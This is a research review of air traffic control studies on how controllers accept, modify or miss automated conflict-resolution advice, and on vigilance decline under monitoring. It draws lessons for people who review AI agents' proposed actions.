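Controllers can modify automated advice, for example by changing a proposed turn by five degrees, so classing their responses only as accept or reject is crude. The MAHALO project recorded such modifications in trials with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden in 2022. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, analyzes the results of 32 of them, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. These controllers had been in the job for an average of 21 years at the Italian site and 16 at the Swedish one.

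The controllers supervised an AI agent that did the routine work, such as handing flights over to the next sector and clearing them to climb or descend. When it detected a conflict, it proposed a new heading for one of the aircraft. The controller could respond in up to five ways:

- **Accept** the heading as given.
- **Nudge** it, for example by adding five degrees to the turn.
- **Adjust** it by turning the same aircraft in the other direction.
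- **Change** it by giving the same aircraft a new altitude instead.
- **Reject** it, which left the controller free to move the other aircraft.

The Italian site had no reject button. Controllers there could change almost everything about the maneuver but could not choose a different aircraft, which is what the NASA controllers had most often tried after a refusal. The Swedish version added a reject button. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, the project's design guidelines, report that controllers generally valued this kind of freedom. They argue that it is worth having even if controllers sometimes make an optimal advisory slightly worse, because people who bear the responsibility also need the authority.

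MAHALO compared three kinds of advice. Personal advisories followed the individual controller's habits, group advisories followed the habits of the participants as a whole, and optimized advisories ignored both and aimed for a safe path with little detour. Before the main trial, each controller solved 36 conflicts by hand, but this was too little data to train a reliable model of each person, so the researchers built the personal advisories from patterns they found in each controller's solutions. In the main trial, every controller handled two conflicts nine times each, once with each combination of the three kinds of advice and three levels of explanation.

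The Swedish controllers generally accepted personal advice as given and often nudged or adjusted the optimized advice. But in one of the two Italian conflicts, controllers generally accepted the optimized advice and nudged the personal and group versions. In the other Italian conflict, acceptance did not differ significantly among the types of advice.

Westin and colleagues trace much of this to how far apart the advice would keep the two aircraft. The rules require at least 5 nautical miles. In Italy, the optimized advisories aimed for about 7 and came early, with small turns. In Sweden, they came later and aimed for more than 10, which many controllers found excessive. Controllers tended to respond more favorably when the proposed distance was close to the one they normally left. In the second Swedish conflict, with the fullest explanation on the screen, controllers whose habits were closer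 to the advice typically reduced the distance by about 1 mile, while the rest reduced it by more than 3.

Both a 7-mile and a 10-mile margin are safe, so most of these corrections were about efficiency and personal style. But they show that the controllers were looking at the advice, since someone approving by reflex would not have shortened the detour. A record of small changes may be more useful than the number of refusals for judging whether a reviewer is paying attention.

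At the lowest of the three levels of explanation, the controller saw only a line showing the proposed heading. The middle level added a diagram of the speeds and headings that would cause a conflict. The highest level also included a short text that explained the solution and gave the intended distance between the aircraft. The researchers had expected more explanation to make controllers more receptive, but it had no overall effect. If anything, controllers were slightly less receptive when given more explanation.

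This is probably because the explanations made it easier for controllers to see where they disagreed with the advice. A controller who likes a margin of 7 miles may accept a line shown without explanation, but will probably shorten the detour after reading that the software is aiming for 10. When they saw more explanation, controllers whose preferences were already close to the advice tended to respond as favorably as before or more so, while those whose preferences were further away usually became less favorable.

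That is a good result for oversight, because the explanation helped people tell advice they wanted from advice they didn't. Westin and colleagues accordingly argue that transparency should help the operator make an informed decision, which may well be to refuse the advice. Cocchioni and colleagues lean toward a different conclusion. They report that personalized advice with little explanation brought the highest benefits, and remark that transparency isn't required as long as the system is doing the right thing. But the reviewer is supposed to find out whether the system is doing the right thing.

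Conformal advice has a similar drawback, in that controllers can accept it because it looks familiar. Westin warns that such systems can influence trust regardless of how well they perform. If the software has learned a controller's habits, it may also have learned that controller's mistakes, which the same controller is the least likely person to notice when reviewing the advice. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* covers 16 papers, most of them about how to model controllers or get them to accept more advice. It notes that research on air traffic advice has paid little attention to the danger that a system designed for high acceptance becomes too persuasive.

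The survey also discusses a proposal from the 2015 follow-up that software begin by imitating each controller and move gradually toward more efficient solutions as trust grows. This might raise both acceptance and efficiency, but controllers would then approve the later, less familiar advice partly because of trust they had formed when the software was copying them.

### Newer trials and the lack of operational figures

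More recent projects have tested similar tools but published little about what controllers did with the advice. In March 2025 the French aviation university ENAC and Airbus Defence and Space ran trials for the European project JARVIS. According to ENAC (2025), controllers worked with a conflict tool alone, then with a version that ranked its solutions by expert judgment, then with one that used AI to rank them by what controllers tend to prefer. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* lists eight participants, each with more than ten years of experience. ENAC planned another session for May 2025 and promised results by the end of that year, but no acceptance figures seem to have appeared.

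AWARE, another European project, was due to run until 30 November 2026, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *AWARE* page. *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's conflict tool, which has two modes. In advisory mode the controller makes and carries out every decision. In execution mode the software notifies the controller of its planned maneuver, allows time to accept or reject it, initially 30 seconds, and then carries out the maneuver itself.

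The AWARE tool also allows for the time a review takes, since a turn that was safe when the controller started reading may no longer be safe when the pilot receives it. It checks each proposed maneuver as if the aircraft began it immediately, after 15 seconds and after 30 seconds, and treats it as conflict-free only if all three paths are clear. After 30 seconds the proposal expires and the software calculates again. As with JARVIS, figures on how controllers responded do not seem to be public yet.

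A later ENAC trial, HYPERSOLVER, tested an AI tool that assigns flights to controllers and helps manage conflicts. In June 2025, researchers used questionnaires to measure awareness, workload and trust (ENAC, 2025). In Britain, a project involving the air traffic service NATS planned a 2026 experiment in which an AI agent would receive live traffic information, according to Aerospace America. The experiment was meant to compare such agents' performance with that of controllers, not to test how well controllers review advice.

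No acceptance rate from live traffic has been found for advice on resolving conflicts. Controllers may not receive such advice in live operations. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes the tools now in use as pointing out possible conflicts and predicting flight paths, but not suggesting what to do. The FAA's SMART tool does give advice in live operations, but on congestion, and the published count of reroutes excludes any suggestions that people rejected.

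### Why acceptance ranged from 46% to 95%

Much of the range in acceptance rates comes from how the advice reached the controller. In the NASA trial, asking for a solution took one click and canceling it took little more, so controllers could look at a solution without firmly intending to use it. In MUFASA and its follow-up, the advice arrived on its own, and a controller who refused it had to work out another solution. Acceptance rates of 46% in the first case and 66% in the second therefore don't mean that the NASA controllers were stricter. The effort required after the decision also affected acceptance. The NASA controllers were much more willing to accept a solution when they could send it by data link than when they had to read it out.

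In MUFASA and the follow-up, the researchers promised controllers that the advice would always work, which gave them a reason to accept it without checking. They also encouraged controllers to look for something better, and so gave them permission to refuse. The Irish controllers and the Swedish trainees seem to have used that permission more than the experienced Swedes did.

The 95% acceptance rate is also the least certain. Even if the 20 decisions had been independent, a 95% confidence interval around 19 acceptances would run from about 76% to 99%. They weren't independent, because each of the five controllers made four of them. One controller with stronger opinions could have changed the result considerably.

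MUFASA provides a rough baseline for distinguishing preference from deference. Controllers refused a quarter of their own earlier solutions, which suggests that people who feel free to choose will turn down a good deal of sound advice. The experienced Swedish controllers refused only one advisory in twenty, although half of the advice followed someone else's style. They may have been deferring to the automated adviser, or they may have seen several solutions as equally good and found no reason to object. Their questionnaire answers give some support to both explanations, and the click log would look the same in either case.

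Only advice that deserves to be refused could separate the two. The table compares the trials that reported what controllers did with the advice.

| Trial | Controllers | How the advice arrived | Available responses | What controllers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, 2012 | 5 front-line managers | On request | Implement, modify or cancel | Implemented 118 of 258 solutions (46%) |
| MUFASA | 16, mostly en route controllers | Uninvited, with 15 seconds to answer | Accept or reject | Accepted 337 of 512 (66%): 75% of their own solutions, 57% of a colleague's |
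| Follow-up, 2015, experienced group | 5 | Uninvited | Accept or reject | Accepted 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Follow-up, 2015, trainees | 9 | Uninvited | Accept or reject | Accepted 26 of 36 (72%) |
| MAHALO, Italy, 2022 | 18 analyzed | Uninvited, from an agent doing the routine work | Accept, nudge, adjust or change | No overall rate published; optimized advice did best in one of two conflicts |
| MAHALO, Sweden, 2022 | 14 analyzed | Uninvited, from an agent doing the routine work | Accept, nudge, adjust, change or reject | No overall rate published; controllers generally accepted personal advice as given |

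## Experiments in which some of the advice was wrong

Researchers can measure how often people catch wrong proposals only if they know which proposals are wrong, so some have run air traffic experiments with errors they planned themselves. Others have since run similar tests on users of AI agents, using a planted command.

It also helps to have people do the same task with no advice. Otherwise it is hard to tell whether the advice misled anyone, since a person who accepts a bad turn might have chosen it unaided.

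### A position error that made the advice wrong

In an experiment Borst and colleagues published in 2017, the advice was wrong because it was based on wrong data. The participants were 16 students and staff at Delft University of Technology. They knew the basics of air traffic control and had used the display before, but none had worked as a controller. They watched about 11 aircraft at a time, all at the same altitude, while software occasionally proposed how to resolve a conflict or send an aircraft to its exit from the sector.

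A participant had 30 seconds to inspect each advisory, rate their agreement with it on a slider, and click accept or reject. If they did nothing, the software would carry out the advisory when the time ran out, so this was management by exception.

To check an advisory, participants could open a circular diagram around any aircraft, showing the headings and speeds it could fly. Each nearby aircraft added a triangle covering the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict with that aircraft, and anything outside all the triangles looked safe. Each triangle pointed roughly toward the aircraft it belonged to and was wider if that aircraft was close, so a trained user could match triangles to aircraft by eye.

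The triangles depended on positions that the aircraft broadcast, while the main display showed positions from radar. In half of the measured runs, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its place on the radar. Field studies have found errors that large in real position reports. The faulty report shifted the aircraft's triangle, which could open a gap in the diagram that looked safe but led to a loss of separation. A participant could discover the error only by noticing that a triangle didn't line up with any aircraft on the radar.

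As a result, three of the four advisories in each faulty run were wrong. Each participant received ten sound advisories and six wrong ones over the four measured runs. The researchers mixed these runs with three that had no advisories. The participants knew that position errors could occur and had seen two during training, but they didn't know how many to expect.

Half the participants had a display that linked each danger zone, shown as a triangle, to its aircraft. Clicking a triangle highlighted its aircraft on the radar, and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its triangle. The other half had to match triangles to aircraft by eye.

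Both groups accepted most of the sound advice, but they often accepted wrong advice too. The group with the linked display rejected more of the wrong advice, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 16 participants, two rejected none of their wrong advisories, and only three rejected all or nearly all of them. Two of those three had worked out an efficient way to search, by clicking on the triangles to find the aircraft linked to them.

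No advisory expired, and wrong advisories went through only when someone clicked accept. Like MUFASA, the experiment did not test what happens when a reviewer doesn't respond in time.

### Accepting advice to gain control

The researchers took a second measure from what the participants said as they thought aloud. They counted a fault as diagnosed if the participant picked out the right aircraft and explained that its reported position lagged behind the radar. In the more complex traffic, the group with the linked display diagnosed significantly more faults (p = 0.046). This is fairly weak evidence, since it comes from two groups of eight and is one of many comparisons in the paper. Strangely, this group's success in diagnosing faults was not reflected in how its members rejected advice. Some of them evidently understood that the data were wrong and accepted the advice anyway.

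In the simulator Borst and colleagues used, participants could not steer an aircraft until it had received an advisory. After that, they could control it by hand whether they had accepted or rejected the advice. Ten of the 16 participants used the accept and reject buttons to gain control of aircraft and then solved the traffic problem themselves, so clicking accept did not always mean they agreed with the advice. Borst and colleagues suspect that many chose accept because that button was above the reject button and easier to reach.

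Other participants noticed an error but misread it. They thought the aircraft's reported position was off to one side, which would make the advice inefficient rather than dangerous. They accepted the turn with a slight adjustment and had to give more instructions later because they had missed the real fault.

This complicates the result, but it doesn't explain all the acceptances. One of the two people who accepted every wrong advisory was not among the ten who were trying to gain control. That person also gave fewer manual instructions than the task required, so they probably weren't correcting bad advice afterward. All three people who rejected nearly all the wrong advice were among the ten. People who want to handle the traffic themselves may look at it more closely, but with so few participants the pattern could easily be chance.

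A reviewer who accepts first and corrects later can still be exercising oversight, but only if the action can be undone in time. An air traffic controller can usually turn an aircraft again a minute later, but a developer who approves a delete command may be unable to recover the data.

The Delft experiment can't give a clean measure of how often people catch wrong advice. The researchers did not measure how many aircraft eventually came too close together, which would have shown whether participants who accepted bad advice later fixed it. The three wrong advisories in each run were also not independent tests, because the same faulty aircraft caused them all, and a participant who found it early could catch the rest more easily. Professional controllers would probably be better at spotting a conflict, but they would also have much less reason to expect a fault than participants in an experiment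 where 38% of the advice was wrong.

### Advice that was wrong one time in ten

Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues used a much simpler task and collected far more decisions in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (*Psychological Science*, 2021). Their 24 participants, mostly in their early twenties, came from psychology courses and a community research pool in Western Australia. Each made 2,400 decisions over two sessions of about 90 minutes, or roughly 800 an hour.

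On each trial, two aircraft flew toward a crossing point at the same altitude, and the participant had eight seconds to decide whether they would come within 5 nautical miles of each other. Pairs in conflict would pass within 1.5 miles of each other and the others would stay at least 8.5 miles apart, so no pair was borderline. The participant made half of the decisions alone. For the other half, a label under each aircraft gave the software's answer, "conflict" or "non-conflict", which was wrong on one randomly chosen trial in every ten. The software did not propose maneuvers.

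Participants were right 89% of the time without advice, 94% of the time with correct advice, and 73% of the time with wrong advice. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who answered correctly after getting wrong advice had rejected it. Participants therefore caught 73% of the wrong advice, and they rejected about 6% of the correct advice.

These percentages can be turned into a count of errors per 1,000 decisions:

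| | Person alone | Software alone | Person with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total errors | 110 | 100 | 81 |
| Software wrong, person agreed | – | – | 27 |
| Software right, person disagreed | – | – | 54 |

Participants and the software together made fewer errors than either did alone. But participants who saw the software's advice misjudged 27 of the 100 pairs that the software got wrong. Working alone, they would have misjudged about 11 of those pairs, so the advice caused about 16 extra errors. It also prevented about 45 errors on the other 900 pairs.

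The people whose accuracy improved most with correct advice also tended to lose the most accuracy when the advice was wrong. The correlation was 0.79, which is very strong for differences between people. Participants' ratings of their trust in the software were not significantly related to either gains or losses.

### How advice affects a decision

Strickland and colleagues wanted to know whether people were checking the aircraft at all or just reading the label. They fitted a model called a *linear ballistic accumulator*, which treats a decision as a race between two running totals of evidence, one for "conflict" and one for "non-conflict". Each total starts at a random level *k* and grows in a straight line at a rate *v*, which varies from trial to trial. The first to reach its threshold *b* determines the answer. If *t* is the time needed to see the aircraft and press the key, then:

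response time = *t* + (*b* − *k*) ÷ *v*

What the person sees on the screen speeds up one total and slows down the other. Advice could affect the race in three ways. It could speed up the total for the recommended answer (excitation), slow down the total for the opposite answer (inhibition), or lead people to change their thresholds, the amount of evidence they require before answering.

Excitation is the risky mechanism, because a label that adds enough evidence to the recommended answer can bring it to its threshold before the person has learned anything from the aircraft. Inhibition can't do this. It slows one answer without moving the other closer to its threshold, so the person still has to get evidence from the screen.

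The model pointed mainly to inhibition. Excitation was much smaller, and changes in the thresholds had little effect on performance. The raw response times fit this explanation. When the advice was correct, people took 2.08 seconds to answer, about the same as the 2.03 seconds they took alone. They should have been faster with correct advice if they had simply been reading the label. When the advice was wrong, people who still answered correctly took 2.48 seconds, compared with 2.02 seconds for matching pairs without advice.

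The participants therefore kept looking at the aircraft while making hundreds of decisions an hour. This is encouraging for high-volume review because it shows that a fast pace doesn't automatically make people approve without checking. But the participants had all the information they needed and could answer the question with one look, which is often not true for people reviewing a coding agent's commands.

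Correctly rejecting wrong advice took about 23% longer than making the same judgment alone. If most proposals are sound, the average review time mostly reflects easy approvals, so an organization that sets quotas by that average may leave reviewers too little time to catch the bad ones. The advice didn't save any time in this experiment, and in the first session people were slower with it than without it.

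The participants also had unusually good reasons to keep checking the advice. The researchers warned them that the software made mistakes and that they would be penalized much more for accepting wrong advice than for rejecting correct advice. After each wrong answer, they were shown the right one. A controller or developer rarely gets such immediate feedback, and a mistaken approval may go unnoticed for days.

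The participants also had no other task. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency about automation occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Strickland and colleagues expect that people might rely on the advice alone if they knew that the software was more accurate than they were, or if accepting wrong advice had only minor consequences. Both could plausibly be true for someone approving routine commands from a capable coding agent. Two sessions are also too short to show how detection declines over months of similar work.

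### Professional controllers and imperfect aids

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested whether experience protects people from bad advice. Experienced, fully qualified controllers worked in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which controllers would share decisions with pilots. An automated aid helped them deal with conflicts between aircraft.

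In the first experiment the aid worked reliably, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it. In the second experiment it was sometimes inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it. Their professional experience did not prevent this. A result about a single conflict is less precise than one based on thousands of decisions, because each controller contributes so little data, but it is closer to the rare failure that worries people in real control rooms.

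*Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) reports a later experiment in which controllers handled traffic where some aircraft maneuvered freely and were no longer the controllers' responsibility. With reliable automation, the controllers detected more conflicts, and detected them sooner, than they did by hand. When the automation was imperfect, their performance fell significantly, even though they felt more confident about working without it than they did when it was reliable.

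Rovira and Parasuraman compared automation that tended to miss conflicts with automation that tended to raise false alarms. Performance was marginally worse with the automation that missed conflicts. Such a difference is to be expected, because a false alarm gives the controller something to inspect and dismiss, while a missed conflict produces no alert. Having a controller approve each proposal does not address problems the software misses.

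In both of these experiments, people did worse when an aid was imperfect. Trapsilawati and co-authors reached a more favorable conclusion in 2016, in *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*. Unlike the other two aids, theirs both detected conflicts and recommended how to resolve them. They divided 24 participants equally between medium and dense traffic. Each participant worked with no aid, with a reliable aid, and with two versions of an unreliable aid, which differed in how much time there was before a second conflict.

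The aid improved performance and reduced workload compared with manual control, even when it was unreliable. It helped at both levels of traffic and did not reduce participants' awareness of the situation. The researchers recommend such aids as long as they are reliable enough to help on balance.

This does not necessarily contradict Metzger and Parasuraman, who looked at how well controllers detected one conflict. Trapsilawati and co-authors compared performance across whole conditions, where an aid's help with everything else can offset its failures. Strickland's participants showed both effects. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy from 89% to 73%, but their overall accuracy with the software was still about 92%.

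Participants in the 2016 experiment trusted the aid less when it was unreliable, but they depended on it just as much. They may have recognized that an imperfect aid was still worth using, or kept using it out of habit. Either way, an organization can't assume that reviewers who say they distrust a system are checking it more carefully. Strickland and colleagues also found that trust ratings did not predict the effect of the advice.

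Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) tested both novices and professional controllers in another experiment. The resolution aid, along with a display that showed altitudes graphically, helped both groups even when its advice was imperfect. This makes it more plausible that professionals also get the benefits seen in student samples. The two experiments with experienced controllers suggest that professionals also experience the losses.

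### Is imperfect advice better than none?

These experiments show that wrong advice misleads people, including professionals, and that people with good but imperfect advice often do better overall than people with none. In a 2021 talk at NASA, the psychologist Chris Wickens said that a higher degree of automation generally brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. Whether the benefits outweigh the problems depends on how often the advice is wrong and how serious each kind of mistake is.

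If Strickland's participants had responded to advice in the same way however reliable it was, advice would have improved their overall accuracy as long as it was correct more than about 76% of the time. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which few employers would do.

Participants in the experiment were paid by points. They gained one for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting correct advice and lost nine for accepting wrong advice. Someone who followed every recommendation would have earned nothing. At the average accuracies, a participant with advice would score about 373 points in a block of 600 decisions, while one who ignored the advice and judged as well as people did alone would score about 415. The advice therefore made people more accurate but would have lowered their pay. They didn't know the exact weights, so they could not have worked this out. With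 these accuracies, advice raises the score only if the penalty for accepting a wrong recommendation is less than roughly four or five times the penalty for rejecting a correct one.

An approved mistake can easily do more harm than that in air traffic control, where a needless rejection may mean a few minutes of extra work and a bad approval can bring two aircraft too close together. But the real ratio can't be determined from the experiment, because half of the wrong advice was a false warning of a conflict, and accepting it would usually cause an unnecessary turn rather than a dangerous one.

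The same reviewers would be less useful if the software were more accurate. Suppose the advice were correct 99% of the time and people still caught 73% of the errors and rejected 6% of the correct advice. In 1,000 decisions, they would stop about seven of the ten wrong recommendations and reject about 59 correct ones. The software alone would be right 99% of the time, and the person with the software about 94%. The review would be worthwhile only if stopping one wrong recommendation justified rejecting about eight correct ones.

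In practice, with so few errors to find, people would probably reject less of the correct advice, and they might also catch fewer of the errors. Strickland's participants saw about 80 wrong recommendations an hour. If the advice had been wrong once in 1,000 decisions, they would have seen fewer than one an hour at the same pace, so the 73% catch rate measured in the experiment is a poor guide to the catch rate when errors are that rare.

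## How attention changes when controllers monitor instead of control

A controller supervising reliable automation would have less to do than Strickland's participants and far fewer errors to find. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since 1943, when the British air force asked Norman Mackworth why its radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025). Researchers still disagree about what causes this decline, known as the vigilance decrement.

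### Depleted resources or disengagement

One account is that watching is hard work because the observer has to tell signals from non-signals without a pause, which uses up mental resources faster than they recover. Helton (2015) calls this arguably the predominant view. It fits a 1995 meta-analysis, cited by Wohleber (2018), in which people's ability to pick out signals declined more on harder tasks. Lack of sleep also seems to make the decline worse.

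The other explanation is that monitoring is too dull to hold people's attention, so they start responding by routine or thinking about something else. In support of this, researchers have found that people report more off-task thoughts as a session goes on and sometimes do better when the task is more varied or engaging.

These accounts lead to different predictions about someone who approves proposals. If resources run out, the catch rate should fall fastest when proposals are difficult to check and arrive quickly. If people disengage, it should fall fastest when proposals are easy, repetitive and nearly always sound. A more demanding review process would lower the catch rate in the first case and could raise it in the second.

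Grier and co-authors (2003) tested whether people detect fewer signals over time because monitoring takes effort or because it becomes mindless. In an ordinary vigilance task, people press a button when they see a rare signal. Grier's participants also did a version that other researchers had designed to make people respond mindlessly, in which they pressed the button for every ordinary event and held back when the rare signal appeared. Detection declined in both versions, and participants found them equally demanding and stressful, which Grier and co-authors took as evidence for effort rather than mindlessness. Clicking "approve" on a long run of sound proposals and stopping at a bad one has the same structure as the second version, so having to click on every item doesn't necessarily keep a reviewer alert.

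Several newer theories combine the two accounts. According to one, mental resources stay constant, but people gradually lose control of them, so more go to mind-wandering. According to another, people keep weighing the task against whatever else they could be doing. On that view, a developer with other work waiting would be especially likely to stop reading permission prompts.

As vigilance declines, a reviewer may become less able to tell good proposals from bad ones, may want stronger evidence before objecting, or may not take in some items. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2021 study found all three changes, but later studies using the same method found robust evidence only for the last two. A reviewer who wants stronger evidence rejects fewer sound proposals as well as fewer bad ones, and so could seem to be improving. A reviewer who doesn't take in an item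 can let through even an obvious error.

### The same traffic, controlled or monitored

Before their work on unreliable aids, Metzger and Parasuraman compared the two roles directly in a 2001 experiment. Certified controllers either controlled simulated traffic or monitored it. When in control, they found conflicts and resolved them by giving instructions. As monitors, they only clicked a button when they noticed a conflict, because under the Free Flight proposal pilots would keep their own aircraft apart. The researchers used the same traffic in both roles, but rotated the map and changed the names so that the controllers wouldn't recognize it. Moderate traffic averaged 11 aircraft and dense traffic averaged 17.

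The paper's abstract gives 18 controllers and reports that both passive monitoring and high density made conflict detection worse. A set of notes on the paper, *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, gives 14 controllers but has the detailed results:

- Controllers missed 65% of the conflicts in dense traffic and 15% in moderate traffic. Their role made no significant difference to how many they missed.
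- They detected conflicts 251 seconds ahead on average when controlling and 197 seconds ahead when monitoring.
- In dense traffic, monitors detected conflicts almost two minutes later than active controllers did. In moderate traffic, monitoring caused no delay.

An airliner covers about 16 nautical miles in two minutes, so the delay in dense traffic would use up much of the time available to resolve a conflict. Traffic density also affected how many conflicts controllers missed, but whether they were monitoring or actively controlling did not.

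Boredom does not readily explain the delay, because the controllers' workload was about the same in both roles and monitoring did harm only when there was a lot to watch. Metzger and Parasuraman suggest that keeping track of the traffic took less effort in the active role, but that having to resolve conflicts added enough work to offset the difference. They also note that the controllers were new to airspace without fixed routes, and that monitoring might harm performance less among people used to such airspace.

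### What controllers believed about their own awareness

An earlier FAA study, *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control* (Willems and Truitt, 1999), examined whether controllers notice when they are losing track of the traffic. It tested 16 fully qualified controllers from 12 US centers. Each worked four 30-minute runs, two as an active controller and two as a monitor. In each role, a new aircraft arrived about every two minutes in one run and every minute in the other. The monitored traffic was a recording of flights that an expert had controlled.

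About every five minutes, an experimenter rang the controller and asked a question about the traffic. Half the questions were about the present, such as which of two aircraft was higher, and half about the future, such as which would reach a certain point first. The answers were on the screen, so how long a controller took to answer showed how well they knew the situation. At the end of each run, the controllers also had to put aircraft labels back in their places from memory.

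Willems and Truitt conclude that awareness was lower under monitoring and fell further as traffic increased, but their detailed results are narrower. Controllers took about twice as long to answer questions about the present when monitoring heavy traffic as in the other three conditions, which did not differ from one another. Questions about the future showed no effect. In the memory test, controllers placed more labels correctly after active control than after monitoring, and more in light traffic than in heavy.

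The controllers had little sense of being less well informed as monitors. They rated their awareness of aircraft positions and possible violations lower in heavy traffic, but about the same whether they were controlling or monitoring. When the researchers tested all four awareness ratings together, they found a difference between the roles in heavy traffic, but no single rating showed it. The controllers found monitoring less work.

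The overall number and length of the controllers' glances hardly changed when they monitored instead of controlled, although they scanned busy traffic in a more predictable order. Someone checking only whether they were still looking at the screen would have found little wrong.

Reviewers who are asked whether they are checking carefully can honestly say yes without realizing how much they have missed, because people don't usually notice information they never took in. Self-reports can show whether people feel overloaded, but they are much weaker evidence that reviewers understand what they are approving. Asking a developer which server a delete command will affect would be a better test than asking whether they read the command. Trials that measure awareness by questionnaire, as ENAC's HYPERSOLVER trial did, have the same weakness.

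The study has limits. The controllers watched traffic they could not influence and knew that the pilots would not follow any plan they made, so they had little reason to make one. A reviewer who can reject a proposal has more reason to think ahead. The researchers also measured awareness rather than error detection, and slower answers don't show how many bad proposals a reviewer would miss.

### Keeping monitors engaged

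Giving monitors more to do might help if disengagement is the problem. Pop and co-authors tested this in 2012 with 16 undergraduates at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They trained the students for six weeks on an air traffic simulator, then had them spend four weeks monitoring streams of aircraft for failures of the technology meant to prevent conflicts. The researchers compared two levels of engagement and two levels of attentional focus.

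The students' detection declined over time in every condition, except that those in the engaged condition no longer showed a significant decline after extended practice. Engagement therefore helped only once people were used to the work, possibly because the extra activity was itself demanding until it became familiar. That explanation would be consistent with both accounts of the decline.

Later papers sometimes describe the result more broadly. *Gamification in Automated Air Traffic Control* (Badea, de Rooij and colleagues, 2025) cites it as showing that engagement helps air traffic control supervisors detect failures. But the participants in the original study were students, and the benefit depended on practice.

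Badea and colleagues tried a different way of keeping people involved. In their simulation, participants supervised software that handled all the real traffic while they steered fictional flights, shown in blue, through the same airspace. Participants reported better concentration and less boredom, but some found the fictional flights distracting. Given the FAA results, self-reported concentration is weak evidence that people would catch more failures. Badea and colleagues warn that the extra task might compromise safety and recommend trials with professional controllers.

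They also cite a 2022 study by Munyung and co-authors, who asked supervisors questions about the traffic at regular intervals. The questions reduced the peak in workload when the automation failed, but the supervisors were no better at controlling the traffic by hand afterward.

### When the machine finds the conflict

Controllers who approve advisories may not be watching for conflicts at all, because the software finds them and then prompts them for a decision. In May 2015, NASA tested how much controllers lose when they don't search for conflicts themselves. Eight retired controllers, with an average of about 25 years' experience, worked simulated traffic at current levels and at 20% above them. In one condition, they found and resolved conflicts themselves, pressing a key when they spotted one. In the other, the radar display hid all the aircraft until the software predicted a conflict.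 It then showed the traffic with the two conflicting aircraft highlighted, and the controllers had to resolve the conflict without a suggestion from the software.

Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, measured the time from the detection of a conflict to the controller's instruction. Controllers gave an instruction within 30 seconds in 59% of cases when they had found the conflict themselves, and in 49% when the software had found it. The gap was slightly wider in the heavier traffic, at 64% against 51%.

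The comparison gave an advantage to the controllers who searched for themselves. They could study a pair of aircraft for some time before pressing the key that started the clock, while controllers in the hidden-display condition started the clock when they first saw the traffic. The hidden-display group also could not tidy overlapping labels beforehand. Some of the ten-point difference may therefore reflect reading time and clutter rather than worse decisions.

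A second analysis made the result look weaker still. In *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, Mercer, Gabets and colleagues analyzed only the 60-minute runs, leaving out the 20-minute runs included in the first analysis. The figures were 53% when controllers found the conflict and 51% when the software did. Average times pointed the other way, at 68 seconds with controller detection and 45 seconds with software detection, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.088).

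The controllers also remained fairly aware of the traffic. They answered between 70% and 78% of questions about it correctly, with no significant difference between conditions. When the software did the searching, they took about one second longer to answer (7.1 seconds instead of 6.1) and reported a lower workload. The researchers suggest that controllers may have grown tired during the longer runs in which they had to do everything.

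Response speed is a poor measure of quality here. Recordings showed that controllers who had been watching the traffic sometimes deliberately delayed an instruction to fit it into a larger plan. When software detected conflicts for them, controllers tended to "see and fix", acting soon after a conflict appeared. The display encouraged this by hiding aircraft again once the software no longer predicted a conflict. A controller who had turned an aircraft had to bring it back on screen by hand to return it to its route, and some may have chosen simpler altitude changes to avoid this extra step.

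A reviewer called in by a permission prompt is in a similar position. They may handle the item on the screen quickly and correctly but know little about what came before it or what should come next. NASA's results suggest that this lack of context needn't slow the immediate decision much, but they don't show whether it makes the decision worse.

### Time on task, low workload and rare errors

People often blame poor monitoring on long stretches of work, too little to do, or the rarity of problems. These conditions tend to occur together in automated control rooms, but they are separate causes and call for different remedies. The controller and student experiments varied only some of them.

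| Study | Time on task | Workload | Rarity of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metzger and Parasuraman, 2001 | Not varied | Two traffic levels; monitoring did not change workload | Not varied |
| Willems and Truitt, 1999 | 30 minutes in every run | Two traffic levels; monitoring lowered workload | Not varied |
| Pop and co-authors, 2012 | Tracked during monitoring and over weeks of practice | Two levels of engagement | Not varied |
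| NASA, 2015 | 20 or 60 minutes | Two traffic levels; software detection lowered workload | Not varied |

Time on task can't explain the main result of the FAA study, since every run lasted half an hour. In other studies, its effect has depended on the task. In a two-hour laboratory test modeled on an automated radar display, 48 men watched 4, 8 or 16 aircraft symbols for changes that occurred 20 times an hour. Performance declined only in the group with 16 symbols. In a similar test, professional controllers detected changes faster than other people, but both groups slowed down after about 90 minutes. Even when average performance declines smoothly, individuals often don't show the same pattern, so a single time limit would be too long for some reviewers and unnecessarily short for others.

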